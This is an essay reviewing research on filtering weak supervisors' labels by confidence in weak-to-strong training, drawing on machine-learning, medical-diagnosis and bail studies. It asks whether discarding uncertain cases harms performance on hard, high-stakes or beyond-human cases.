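When ten hard cases are left, each one counts as much as 90 easy ones, even if its label is wrong. Weighting cannot help when none are left. Lang and colleagues make the same point about their setting, where the labelled and unlabelled cases never overlap. In the example of the eight proofs, no choice of weights on A to D would give the student any information about E to H.

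Weighting can also fail when some hard cases survive filtering, because the surviving cases are not a random sample of the hard ones. Neither weighting nor a quota for hard questions helps with topics on which the supervisor was never confident.

Weighting supervisors can help more than weighting cases, provided that at least one supervisor is reliable on those cases. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained supervisors on ordinary photographs and had them label distorted ones. For 11 of 19 types of distortion, a student trained in the usual way on these labels did worse than its supervisor. Their method, RAVEN, uses several supervisors and learns how much weight to give each one while it trains the student.

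RAVEN trains the student first on the easy cases, on which all the supervisors agree, and then on the whole dataset. The easy cases prepare the student to learn from the uncertain ones but do not replace them. Jeon and colleagues report gains of more than 30% over the best alternative methods when the supervisors had trained on a different kind of data from the student. In most tests, the supervisor with the most weight at the end was also the most accurate, although the method had no access to correct labels.

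### Easy training data that worked almost as well

Theory can show when easy-to-hard generalization is possible, but not how often it happens. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known evidence that it is common. Hase and colleagues trained one copy of a language model on easy data and another on an equal amount of hard data, all correctly labelled, then tested both on hard questions only. Most filtering experiments don't match both the number and the accuracy of labels in this way.

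The main model was Llama 2 70B, which is now old. The table shows the main split between easy and hard questions for each dataset.

| Dataset | Easy training questions | Hard test questions |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | grades 3 to 5 | grade 8 |
| MMLU (science and mathematics subjects) | high school | college |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | combine 1 or 2 facts | combine 4 or 5 facts |
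| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps |

The researchers trained the model in three ways. They put eight to ten solved examples in the prompt without changing the model, trained a simple classifier on its internal activations, or fine-tuned a small set of added parameters. The last two methods used 160 examples. They then calculated the supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

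The three terms are the student's accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy data, without training, and after training on hard data. An SGR of 100% means that easy data worked as well as hard data. Unlike PGR, which measures improvement over the supervisor, SGR measures improvement over the untrained student, so it excludes ability the student already had.

In most tests, the SGR was between 70% and 100%. With examples in the prompt, easy and hard data worked equally well on ARC and MMLU. But when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, easy data transferred less well to hard questions, although it worked as well as hard data on the full test set.

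One of their seven measures of difficulty is particularly relevant to weak supervision because it ranks questions by how poorly smaller models, with about 7 billion parameters, predict the answers. The smaller models stand in for a supervisor and the larger model for a student. The results were similar with this measure, so they don't depend entirely on human judgements of difficulty.

The researchers also trained the model on much easier questions and tested it on college science and mathematics. The SGR was 74% with grade 8 questions and 57% with grade 3 questions. Training on grade 3 questions therefore still produced more than half of the gain from training on college questions, though the benefit fell as the gap in difficulty widened.

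A high SGR does not show that training taught the model much. If hard data and easy data each raise accuracy from 50% to 52%, the SGR is 100% even though neither helped much. Ten examples in a prompt are unlikely to teach college physics, and Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has rather than teach it new skills. They also could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions and their answers during its original training.

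### Training on one level of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. For each of their six datasets, they fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each of the ten difficulty bins and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

Training mostly helped on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. When Qwen2.5 14B trained on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, it did well on questions of similar difficulty but much worse on the harder half of the dataset. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and at large gaps some models did worse than before fine-tuning. This happened in both directions, and on BBH, models trained on the hardest questions got worse at the easy ones.

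On ARC, fine-tuning on any one difficulty bin barely changed performance on the others. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well across difficulty levels, but the Llama models mostly did not transfer at all.

This evidence supports the third premise, but the experiment restricted the training data more than a typical filter does. Each copy was trained on questions from only one tenth of the difficulty range, while a filter usually leaves a mixture with a few hard cases. Kordi and colleagues did not test mixtures. Their training sets were also small, with about 1,200 questions per bin in MMLU-Pro but only 117 in ARC and about 130 in GSM8K.

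Some of the lost accuracy may come from the training method rather than the difficulty gap. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on ordinary question-and-answer pairs from MATH, and its accuracy on the test fell from 68.8% to 23.6%. Fine-tuning it on written-out reasoning gave 42.0%, still lower than before fine-tuning. An instruction-tuned model has already been trained extensively to solve problems, and imitating short reference answers can undo some of that training. This could explain why accuracy for distant bins fell below the untrained model's in Kordi and colleagues' experiment, but not why accuracy was higher for nearby bins than for distant ones.

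### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

In studies that use reinforcement learning, hard training data tends to give better results. Chen and colleagues trained five copies of a model with GRPO, each on one of the five difficulty levels in MATH. The copies trained on hard levels also did well on easy questions, but those trained on easy levels did poorly on hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of questions from each level, the copies trained on Levels 4 and 5 had the highest overall accuracy.

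The size of the advantage is uncertain because Chen and colleagues saved several versions of each copy during training and chose the one that scored best on the same balanced test they used to compare the copies. This inflates the scores and could account for some of the differences. In an earlier comparison, the five copies had nearly identical average scores across the levels but differed considerably on individual levels. An engineer who looked only at the average would not have noticed that a copy trained on easy questions was worse at hard ones.

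*Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus and colleagues, 2025) also used GRPO, but measured difficulty by a language model's performance. According to Kordi and colleagues' summary, training on the hardest problems gave the largest gains and consistently beat training on the whole dataset, while easy problems added little.

This fits how GRPO works, since a problem contributes nothing to training when every attempt at it succeeds. With eight attempts per problem, one that the student solves 30% of the time is nearly three times as likely to contribute as one that it solves 95% of the time.

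The advantage of hard problems in these experiments depends on reliable answers, and weak labels would reduce it. GRPO would reward the student for matching the supervisor, so on problems the supervisor usually gets wrong, the student would earn most of its rewards for wrong answers.

According to Kordi and colleagues, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that models fine-tuned to solve easy problems did not necessarily solve harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy problems could still judge answers to harder ones. With reinforcement learning, training only on easy tasks could even beat training on all tasks. This may be because recognising a good solution takes less skill than writing one. If so, an engineer could train a reward model on the confident labels and use it to score the student's attempts at the questions that the filter discarded.

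### Why the studies disagree

The table compares the five studies. They differ in several ways at once, so no single factor is certain to explain the disagreement.

| Study | Whose difficulty | Training | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | mostly people's, also smaller models' | prompts, classifiers and fine-tuning | easy data nearly as good as hard |
| Sun and colleagues | people's | reinforcement learning | easy data works through a reward model |
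| Kordi and colleagues | many models' | fine-tuning | gains mostly at nearby levels |
| Chen and colleagues | people's | reinforcement learning | hard data better |
| Pikus and colleagues | a model's | reinforcement learning | hardest data best |

Kordi and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to human ratings of difficulty. People and models often find different questions hard, so a training set that people call easy can contain many questions that are hard for the model. If 30% of the questions in a 160-question easy set from Hase and colleagues were hard for the model, it would be learning from 48 hard questions. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues found similar results when they used smaller models to measure difficulty.

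The size of the difficulty gap between training and test questions probably matters more. High-school and college questions overlap in difficulty, while the first and last of ten bins do not. Hase and colleagues also saw the benefit shrink when they trained on grade 3 questions instead of grade 8 questions. For a filter, this suggests that the gap between the hardest cases it keeps and the cases the student will face matters more than the average difficulty of the training set.

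### Drawing out a skill or teaching one

Whether the student already has the skill could also explain much of the disagreement. If it does, training only has to prompt the student to use the skill, and easy cases may do that as well as hard ones. Otherwise, the student has to learn something the easy cases may not contain.

Suppose a student has to learn the pass mark for an essay exam from a supervisor's labels. The essays are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100. The true pass mark is 50, but the supervisor uses 60, so it wrongly fails essays between 50 and 60, which make up 10% of the total. The supervisor is least sure about essays close to its own pass mark, and a filter removes all those within 10 points of it, from 50 to 70.

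All the remaining labels are correct, but any pass mark between 50 and 70 fits them equally well. A student with no other information might choose the midpoint, 60, and repeat the supervisor's mistake exactly without having seen a wrong label. A student that had already learned from other exams that the pass mark is about 52 could keep that estimate and get only 2% of essays wrong. Without the filter, the wrong labels would have moved this student's estimate towards 60.

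Filtering helps the student whose pass mark is already nearly right, and losing the filtered essays does it little harm. The other student needs correct labels on essays that score between 50 and 60, and more easy essays would not replace them.

How much a student learns from a small amount of data can indicate which situation applies. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, and on DeepScaler, a set of competition mathematics problems. For each, they compared training on a random tenth of the training set with training on all of it.

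| Benchmark | Untrained | A tenth of the questions | All questions | Share of the gain from a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 92% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.1% | 42.4% | 95% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 90% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 88.8% | 91.7% | 11% |

On three of the four benchmarks, a tenth of the questions produced nearly all of the gain. This suggests training mostly improved how the model used skills it already had, or how it presented its answers. Adding more questions of any kind helped little on these benchmarks, so losing the hard ones might not matter much. On the fourth, GSM8K, nearly all of the gain required the larger set.

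Training on the MATH test questions, with their answers, gave 74.0%, the same as training on the separate training questions. If the model had been learning new methods from the examples, seeing the test questions should have given it an advantage.

Results from older models also fit this explanation. Hase and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy data than after training on hard data. They suggest that newer models generalize better because they learn far more before fine-tuning. Losing hard cases might therefore do less harm as students become more capable, at least on tasks that their earlier training covers. It could still do a lot of harm on tasks that no existing text explains how to do.

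### Small and large training sets

Whether easy or hard examples are more useful can also depend on the size of the training set. In *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that learns to separate two classes with a straight boundary. Examples near the boundary are hard, and those far from it are easy. They found that it is better to keep the easy examples when data is scarce and the hard ones when it is plentiful.

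When the student has few training examples, its estimate of the boundary is poor, and easy examples, which lie far from the boundary, improve it most. Once the estimate is roughly right, only examples near the boundary can make it more precise. A confidence filter keeps easy examples whatever the size of the dataset, so on this theory it suits small datasets better than large ones.

The experiments are consistent with this, although they differ in much more than size. Hase and colleagues used at most 320 training examples and found that easy data did well. Tong and colleagues, whose results favoured hard questions, used sets of nearly 600,000 solutions.

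Sorscher and colleagues' analysis assumes that every label is correct. The case for hard examples is weaker when the labels are weak, because a wrong label near the boundary moves the student's estimate of the boundary in the wrong direction. More hard examples do not fix this if the errors are systematic. In the pass-mark example, a thousand more essays scoring between 50 and 60, labeled by the supervisor, would only reinforce the mistaken pass mark of 60.

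Hase and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by deliberately mislabelling MMLU questions, with twice the error rate in the hard data as in the easy data. Once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy data gave better results on hard test questions. In a separate test, they assumed that hard questions cost twice as much to label. With the same budget, buying twice as many easy questions was the better choice more often than not.

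The difference in error rates can be much greater with a weak supervisor, as in Uzunoğlu and colleagues' Omni-MATH results. If wrong labels do as much damage there as they did on MMLU, an engineer would do better to train on the easy problems than on hard ones labeled by the supervisor, even with a large dataset. Hard problems would be worth adding once the engineer had a more reliable source of answers.

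## Whether the hard cases are the high-stakes ones

Even if filtering makes a student worse at hard cases, the harm depends on what those cases are. Failing more olympiad problems does little harm, while approving a dangerous combination of drugs can kill someone. The fourth premise, that the removed cases include those where errors are most harmful, therefore needs its own evidence.

### Difficulty and stakes

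The difficulty of a case is how often the supervisor gets it wrong, and its stakes are how much harm a wrong answer would do. A case can be high or low on either.

| | Easy for the supervisor | Hard for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Correcting the spelling in a casual message | Solving a chess puzzle for fun |
| High stakes | Refusing to delete a live customer database during a routine clean-up | Deciding whether a subtle change to banking software opens a security hole |

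Stakes depend largely on what someone will do with the answer. Suppose a child weighs 12 kg and needs 15 mg of a drug per kilogram, or 180 mg. A pupil who misplaces the decimal point on a test loses a mark, but a nurse who makes the same mistake may give the child ten times the right dose. The calculation is equally hard in both cases, and a confidence filter would probably treat them alike.

High-stakes medical cases can vary widely in difficulty. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated how often doctors miss 15 dangerous diseases or diagnose them late, and how often the patient then dies or suffers permanent disability. The table covers five of these diseases, and its shares of missed cases that end in serious harm are calculated from the study's figures.

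| Disease | US cases a year | Missed or late | Missed cases that end in serious harm | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 1,242,000 | 1.5% | 53% | 10,000 |
| Pneumonia | 1,469,000 | 9.5% | 48% | 68,000 |
| Stroke | 952,000 | 17.5% | 56% | 94,000 |
| Lung cancer | 224,000 | 22.5% | 63% | 32,000 |
| Spinal abscess | 14,000 | 62.1% | 59% | 5,000 |

Doctors are about forty times as likely to miss a spinal abscess as a heart attack, but a missed case of either is almost equally likely to end in serious harm. Across all 15 diseases, that likelihood ranges from 42% to 63%. Some of this uniformity comes from the method, because the researchers started with one general figure for harm per error and adjusted it for each disease. The list also leaves out minor illnesses, so it can't show whether dangerous diseases are harder to diagnose than harmless ones.

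Spinal abscess, the hardest of the 15 diseases to diagnose, accounts for only about 5,000 of their 403,000 serious harms. Stroke, sepsis, pneumonia, blood clots in the veins and lung cancer, which doctors miss between 9.5% and 22.5% of the time, account for 308,000. If training data followed the same pattern, a filter that removed only the hardest cases would do less harm than one that also removed many moderately hard ones.

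### Why costly cases might be harder, or easier

High stakes and difficulty may go together partly because people have already dealt with many of the serious errors that were easy to prevent. Software requires confirmation before it deletes a database, and hospitals have standard tests for chest pain. The trade-press article *Burden of harm from diagnostic error still high* suggests that efforts to improve stroke diagnosis could copy what doctors have done for heart attacks. The high-stakes decisions left to individual judgement would then mostly be those for which nobody has found a simple rule.

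Novel situations can also be both hard and high-stakes. For example, a supervisor has few precedents for judging a new kind of fraud, and nobody has yet built safeguards to limit the losses.

Adversaries make some high-stakes cases hard on purpose. Someone who hides malicious code in a software update will choose a form that reviewers are unlikely to recognise. But a fooled reviewer may be confident that the code is harmless, and then, as with trick questions, the filter keeps a wrong label. This harm differs from the one in the fourth premise.

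High-stakes cases may instead be easier to label correctly. People train harder for high-stakes decisions and seek second opinions on them, so a human supervisor may be most reliable on these cases. Serious problems can also be easier to spot than mild ones.

Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, provide some evidence that the hard cases are the high-stakes ones. They studied 302,837 emergency admissions of older Americans for ten dangerous conditions and counted a possible missed diagnosis when an emergency department had sent the patient home in the previous nine days. After they subtracted the rate of unrelated visits, the rate of possible missed diagnoses was 3.2% overall. It was no more than 5% for eight of the ten conditions, but 10.9% for meningitis and 15.6% for spinal abscess.

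Patients with a possible missed diagnosis were slightly more likely to die within 30 days of admission than other patients (15.7% against 14.9%). But for two types of bleeding in the brain, they were less likely to die (31.5% against 37.5% for one type and 25.3% against 36.3% for the other), probably because doctors recognise severe bleeds at once and mainly miss milder ones. The method counts only patients who reached a hospital ward, so it exaggerates this pattern if some patients died at home after a missed diagnosis.

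The experiments that measured how filtering changes difficulty used mathematics problems and chess puzzles, where no error is more serious than another, so they cannot show whether hard cases tend to be high-stakes. The answer probably varies by field.

### When a more accurate student does more harm

Suppose 95% of cases are routine and an error on one does 1 unit of harm, while the other 5% are hard and an error on one does 100 units. Suppose also that filtering the training labels reduces the student's error rate on routine cases from 10% to 4% but raises it on hard cases from 40% to 50%.

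| Cases | Share | Cost of an error | Error rate, no filter | Error rate, filter | Cost per case, no filter | Cost per case, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 1 | 10% | 4% | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| Hard | 5% | 100 | 40% | 50% | 2.000 | 2.500 |
| All | 100% | – | 11.5% | 6.3% | 2.095 | 2.538 |

The last two columns multiply share, cost and error rate. Filtering nearly halves the number of errors but raises their total cost by 21%.

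The filter saves 0.057 units per case on routine work. Each percentage point added to the error rate on hard cases costs 0.05 units, so filtering pays only if the rise is less than

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.06 \times 1}{0.05 \times 100} = 0.0114$$

or 1.14 percentage points. An error rate of 41% on hard cases would be acceptable, and 42% would not.

A rise this small is very difficult to detect. If an engineer tested the filtered and unfiltered students on separate samples of hard cases, each sample would need about 14,000 cases for a difference of 1.14 points to be statistically significant. Testing both students on the same cases would reduce that number, but the 500-question mathematics test that Shi and colleagues used for most of their results would still be much too small.

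The conclusion depends on how concentrated the high-stakes cases are among the hard ones. If an error does 100 units of harm on only one hard case in ten and 1 unit on the rest, the average error on a hard case does 10.9 units of harm. The ten-point rise then adds 0.0545 units per case, slightly less than the 0.057 that filtering prevents. If high-stakes cases are equally common among routine and hard ones, total harm falls in proportion to the number of errors, and overall accuracy is a good guide.

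The example also assumes that filtering raises errors on hard cases, but experiments have not established this. If a filter removes enough wrong labels to make the student better at hard cases too, there is no trade-off.

### Studies that leave out borderline patients

Medical and court records provide evidence that mathematics cannot, because they show what happened to people. In both fields, researchers often have labels for only some cases.

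Diagnostic studies sometimes compare obviously ill patients with obviously healthy people, which can overstate a test's accuracy. This is called spectrum bias. Suppose a test is right for 95% of clear-cut patients and 60% of borderline ones, and one patient in five is borderline. Its true accuracy is 88%, but a study that excludes the borderline patients will report 95%. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a recent review, warns that developers' datasets may contain too much obvious disease and so inflate the apparent performance of AI systems.

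The size of the effect varies. Researchers often measure it with the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity (the share of ill people a test detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears):

$$\text{DOR} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}} \times \frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{specificity}}$$

They divide the ratio from studies with a suspected flaw by the ratio from studies without it. A result above 1 suggests that the flaw inflates accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that this comparison can miss a bias that raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or does the reverse.

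*Diagnostic Accuracy of Medical Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence for Osteonecrosis* pooled studies of AI systems that detect dying bone tissue in the hip. The odds ratio was 111 in the eight studies with healthy controls and 423 in the four whose controls had other diseases. Spectrum bias predicts the opposite, because patients should be easier to tell from healthy people than from people with other diseases. Different studies tested different systems, which may explain the result. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* reviewed a genetic test for tuberculosis of the spine. Excluding four studies whose controls were not suspected of having the disease made little difference to the results, but only five studies remained, and the plausible range for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%.

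These comparisons concern the patients used to test a system. In *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for the Clinical Assessment of Otitis Media*, Chung, Lim and colleagues (2026) suggest that if developers also drop uncertain cases from training, AI for ear infections may be least useful where doctors most need help. In one study they reviewed, the developers excluded 152 of 1,632 records for reasons ranging from blurred images to indistinguishable diseases, so nobody can tell how many were diagnostically uncertain. Chung and colleagues say that the clinical effect of such exclusions is still unknown.

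The effect on testing is more certain. A test made up only of confidently labelled cases will overstate the student's performance, as a benchmark does when its disputed questions are removed.

### Selective labels

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court or committed another crime. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that bail decisions hide the outcomes that risk-assessment tools are meant to predict. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, lending, financial audits and content moderation.

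Two well-known studies of bail used differences in leniency between judges to recover some of the missing outcomes. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), they relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Suppose a strict judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 90 fail to appear, and a lenient judge releases 800 of a similar 1,000, of whom 160 fail to appear. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, then 70 of the additional 200 defendants failed to appear, a rate of 35%, compared with 15% among those the strict judge released. A model trained on the strict judge's cases would have no examples of the riskier group, and neither judge's records contain outcomes for the 200 people both would detain.

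*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) reports that models trained on such outcomes do worse for groups that judges have historically denied bail. In a simulation based on a child-abuse hotline, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that methods that learned from outcomes did worse when outcomes were available only for the reports staff had chosen to investigate.

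Judges detain people they consider dangerous, so in bail data the perceived stakes directly determine which outcomes are missing. A confidence filter, by contrast, removes high-stakes cases only to the extent that the supervisor is unsure about them.

Selective labels can reverse a model's predictions. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 patients with a normal ECG have heart disease that does not appear on it. Doctors send 45 of these 50 for an invasive test because of their symptoms, along with 50 of the other 950. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 30% of them have heart disease. Doctors test nearly all 1,000.

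| ECG | Share with disease among tested patients | Share with disease among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 0.6% |
| Abnormal | 30% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG is the more worrying result. For untested patients, the reverse is true.

Schubert and colleagues found a similar reversal in data from an American emergency department. They trained three models to predict who would need a blocked artery opened or bypassed, using patients who had had the invasive test. On tested patients, the models had AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. On untested patients, the models' risk scores predicted serious heart problems within 30 days with AUROCs of 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than chance, so patients with lower risk scores tended to have more of these problems.

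The difference between the two outcomes may account for some of the drop. But on the same untested patients, models trained at a Chinese hospital to detect three kinds of heart attack still scored 0.680 to 0.709, while a model trained there on unstable angina scored 0.310. Those kinds of heart attack show up more clearly on an ECG than unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal.

This reversal can occur only when the decision-maker has information the model lacks, such as a patient's symptoms. In most weak-to-strong experiments, the supervisor and the student see the same text, so the reversal is unlikely, but it could occur when human raters know something about a case that isn't in the student's input.

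A study of patients in a coma after cardiac arrest resembles confidence filtering more closely. When doctors withdraw life support, the patient dies and nobody learns whether they could have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients, of whom 1,429 had outcomes that were unknowable for this or a similar reason. At least three experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery if treatment had continued.

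| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate weight on experts' estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Heavy weight on experts' estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The model trained without the uncertain patients appeared to perform very well on the rest. For the excluded patients, whose families might face a decision about life support, it predicted much higher chances of recovery than the experts did, and the AUROC did not reflect this difference. The model in the last row closed the gap, but its Brier score was 0.407, worse than the 0.25 it would have gotten by giving every patient a 50% chance.

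However, the experts' estimates may differ from the patients' actual outcomes. If doctors are generally too pessimistic about such patients, as some researchers fear, the model trained on known outcomes could be more accurate than the gap suggests.

### Classifiers that abstain

A model can also apply a confidence threshold when it is in use, answering only when its confidence is above the threshold. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In each dataset, a misleading cue predicted the right answer for most cases but failed for some groups. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers, then measured each group's accuracy as they raised the threshold.

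Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the least accurate group gained little accuracy or lost some. When the classifier abstained on half of a set of sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the classifier was more often wrong about that group when it was confident.

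In the X-ray dataset, such a group can also have the most at stake. The task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A classifier can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who have fluid but no tube, including those whom nobody has diagnosed or treated. On this dataset, raising the threshold sometimes helped the worst-performing group slightly and sometimes hurt it.

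Jones and colleagues did not filter any training labels, but if one of these classifiers served as a supervisor, a confidence filter would keep many of its confident mistakes on the group where it was least accurate. When the researchers first trained the classifier to be about equally accurate on all groups, raising the confidence threshold improved accuracy for every group. This training method requires knowing each training example's group.

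### Passing hard cases to experts

Defenders of filtering can reply that the student does not need to handle the removed cases. Jones and colleagues note that in medicine and criminal justice, a model can abstain and leave the decision to a human expert. Filtering would then produce a student that handles routine work well and refers the rest to experts.

This works only if the student can recognise such cases without having trained on them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how difficult that is. The paper tests small classifiers trained on the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise requests where a model's answer could have serious consequences. The training examples were synthetic, and the tests used other datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health. With a threshold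 that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes requests, the best classifier caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model used for comparison caught 55%.

The table uses the earlier example and assumes that experts get 10% of hard cases wrong. It shows the cost per case when the student passes different shares of the hard cases to the experts, excluding the cost of the experts' time.

| Hard cases passed to experts | Student trained without a filter | Student trained with a filter |
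|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.10 | 2.54 |
| 43% | 1.45 | 1.68 |
| 89% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.54 |

If the filtered student refers 43% of the hard cases to experts, it does better overall than an unfiltered student working alone. But if the unfiltered student can consult experts too, it does better than the filtered one. Filtering then helps only if the students refer at least 89% of the hard cases. This threshold doesn't depend on how good the experts are, because they would make the same mistakes for either student. It does assume that both students recognise hard cases equally well, and the filtered student might be worse at this because it has never trained on them.

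Lowering the threshold would catch more of the hard cases but create much more work. If the student wrongly flagged 30% of routine cases, experts would have to review 285 of them in every 1,000 cases, on top of the 50 hard ones.

McKenzie and colleagues' test was also easier than real use in one respect, because they filtered the test data by confidence. They used GPT-4o to label the stakes of each request and discarded those it rated ambiguous or labeled with low confidence. Their classifiers also detect stakes rather than difficulty, so they would flag a simple question about a drug dose that the student could answer safely.

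Other results give the reply more support. The classifiers were trained on synthetic examples but still worked on quite different data, and adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where they would be used improved them significantly. An engineer could therefore keep the cases a filter removes and use them, without their labels, to teach the student when to ask for help. This would miss cases where the supervisor was confidently wrong, because the filter does not remove them.

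For referral to help, the experts must also be better than the student at the cases they receive, so it offers no protection on cases that no human can judge. In one study that Chung and colleagues reviewed, four ear specialists assessed the same patients and all agreed on only 57% of them, even after the researchers had set aside the indeterminate cases. Closer attention may not help either. Lin and colleagues note that efforts to catch more spinal abscesses have led to more testing without more accurate diagnosis.

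## Filtering when the model exceeds human ability

The researchers who ran the filtering experiments had correct answers that the supervisor lacked, so they could measure what the student gained or lost. Burns and colleagues checked their students against such answers many times while developing their methods. They note that nobody will have correct answers for tasks that a superhuman model can do and people can't evaluate. If the supervisor is human and the student is more capable than any human, a filter could do the same damage and nobody would be able to measure it.

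### Cases that no human can label

When a small model can only guess at a label, an engineer can ask a larger model or a person for a better one. If the supervisor is already the best human expert, the engineer has no better source for the label.

An expert who knows they are guessing between two answers will report 50% confidence, so any higher threshold removes the case. Any filter on human confidence that works as intended will therefore keep no cases beyond the experts' ability. Experts who show the hard–easy effect will be overconfident on some of these cases, and the filter will keep those cases even though their labels are still guesses.

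Discarding a guess does not harm the student, so any harm from filtering comes from losing cases just inside the human limit. These cases are also the most likely to resemble cases beyond that limit, and the coverage expansion bound guarantees little for unlabelled cases that have no correctly labelled neighbours. Suppose experts can label cases up to difficulty 8, and the student will face cases up to difficulty 10. If a filter keeps nothing above 5, the student has to generalize across five levels of difficulty instead of two.

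The best filters in the earlier experiments would be hard to build when the model exceeds human ability, because the researchers trained them on cases with known answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues defend this approach by noting that correct labels are plentiful for well-studied benchmarks and scarce elsewhere, so a network can learn on one benchmark and filter another. But people know the answers to both benchmarks. For cases beyond human ability, there is no record of when the human supervisor was right.

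The AIME experiment is encouraging because the students improved on problems that the supervisor could rarely solve. This suggests that labels for problems the supervisor can solve can be enough. But the students had also learned from a great deal of human mathematics, and the researchers needed the AIME answers to know that the method had worked.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested a chain in which each trained student supervises the next, larger one. The gains compounded, and the chain did better than having the weakest model supervise the largest student directly. People could start a similar chain by supervising a model slightly more capable than themselves, but after the first step or two, nobody could check the labels. If each step made 3% of the remaining correct labels wrong and no student corrected any errors, 26% of the labels would be wrong after ten steps.

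### Why a test would not show the loss

A test also needs answers, so if its designers include only questions that experts can answer confidently, it omits the same cases as the filtered training set. In this invented example, 20% of the cases a model will face are too hard for humans to judge. Training on filtered labels makes the model worse at those cases and better at the rest, and the test would show only the improvement.

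| | Within human reach | Beyond human reach | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Accuracy before training | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Accuracy after training | 95% | 40% | 84% |

The test covers only cases that humans can judge, so its score rises from 90% to 95% while true accuracy falls by two points. If errors on the other cases are much more harmful, as in the earlier expected-cost example, total harm could rise sharply despite the higher score.

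The test does limit what true accuracy can be. If $A$ is accuracy within human reach, $B$ is accuracy beyond it and $b$ is the share of cases beyond it, then

$$\text{true accuracy} = (1-b)A + bB$$

With $A$ at 95% and $b$ at 20%, true accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. Adding more test questions of the same kind would measure $A$ more precisely but not narrow this range. The engineer may not know $b$ either.

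Adding the missing cases with the experts' best guesses as answers does not help. Suppose each question has two options, the experts are right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are unrelated to the student's. The student's measured score on these questions is then

$$pB + (1-p)(1-B)$$

because it matches the experts both when they are all right and when they are all wrong.

| Experts' accuracy | Score of a student that is right 60% of the time | Score of a student that is right 90% of the time |
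|---|---|---|
| 80% | 56% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | 34% |

Every student scores 50% when the experts are guessing, and the better student gets the lower score when the experts are usually wrong. A student that had learned to predict the experts' answers, including their mistakes, would score 100% in every row.

For some cases, the correct label becomes clear later. A forecast comes true or doesn't, and a program that looked safe may fail in use. An engineer could keep such cases for testing, even if no expert could have labelled them in advance. But outcomes can take years, and for the most dangerous cases nobody wants to learn the answer from a failure. Some failures may also go unnoticed.

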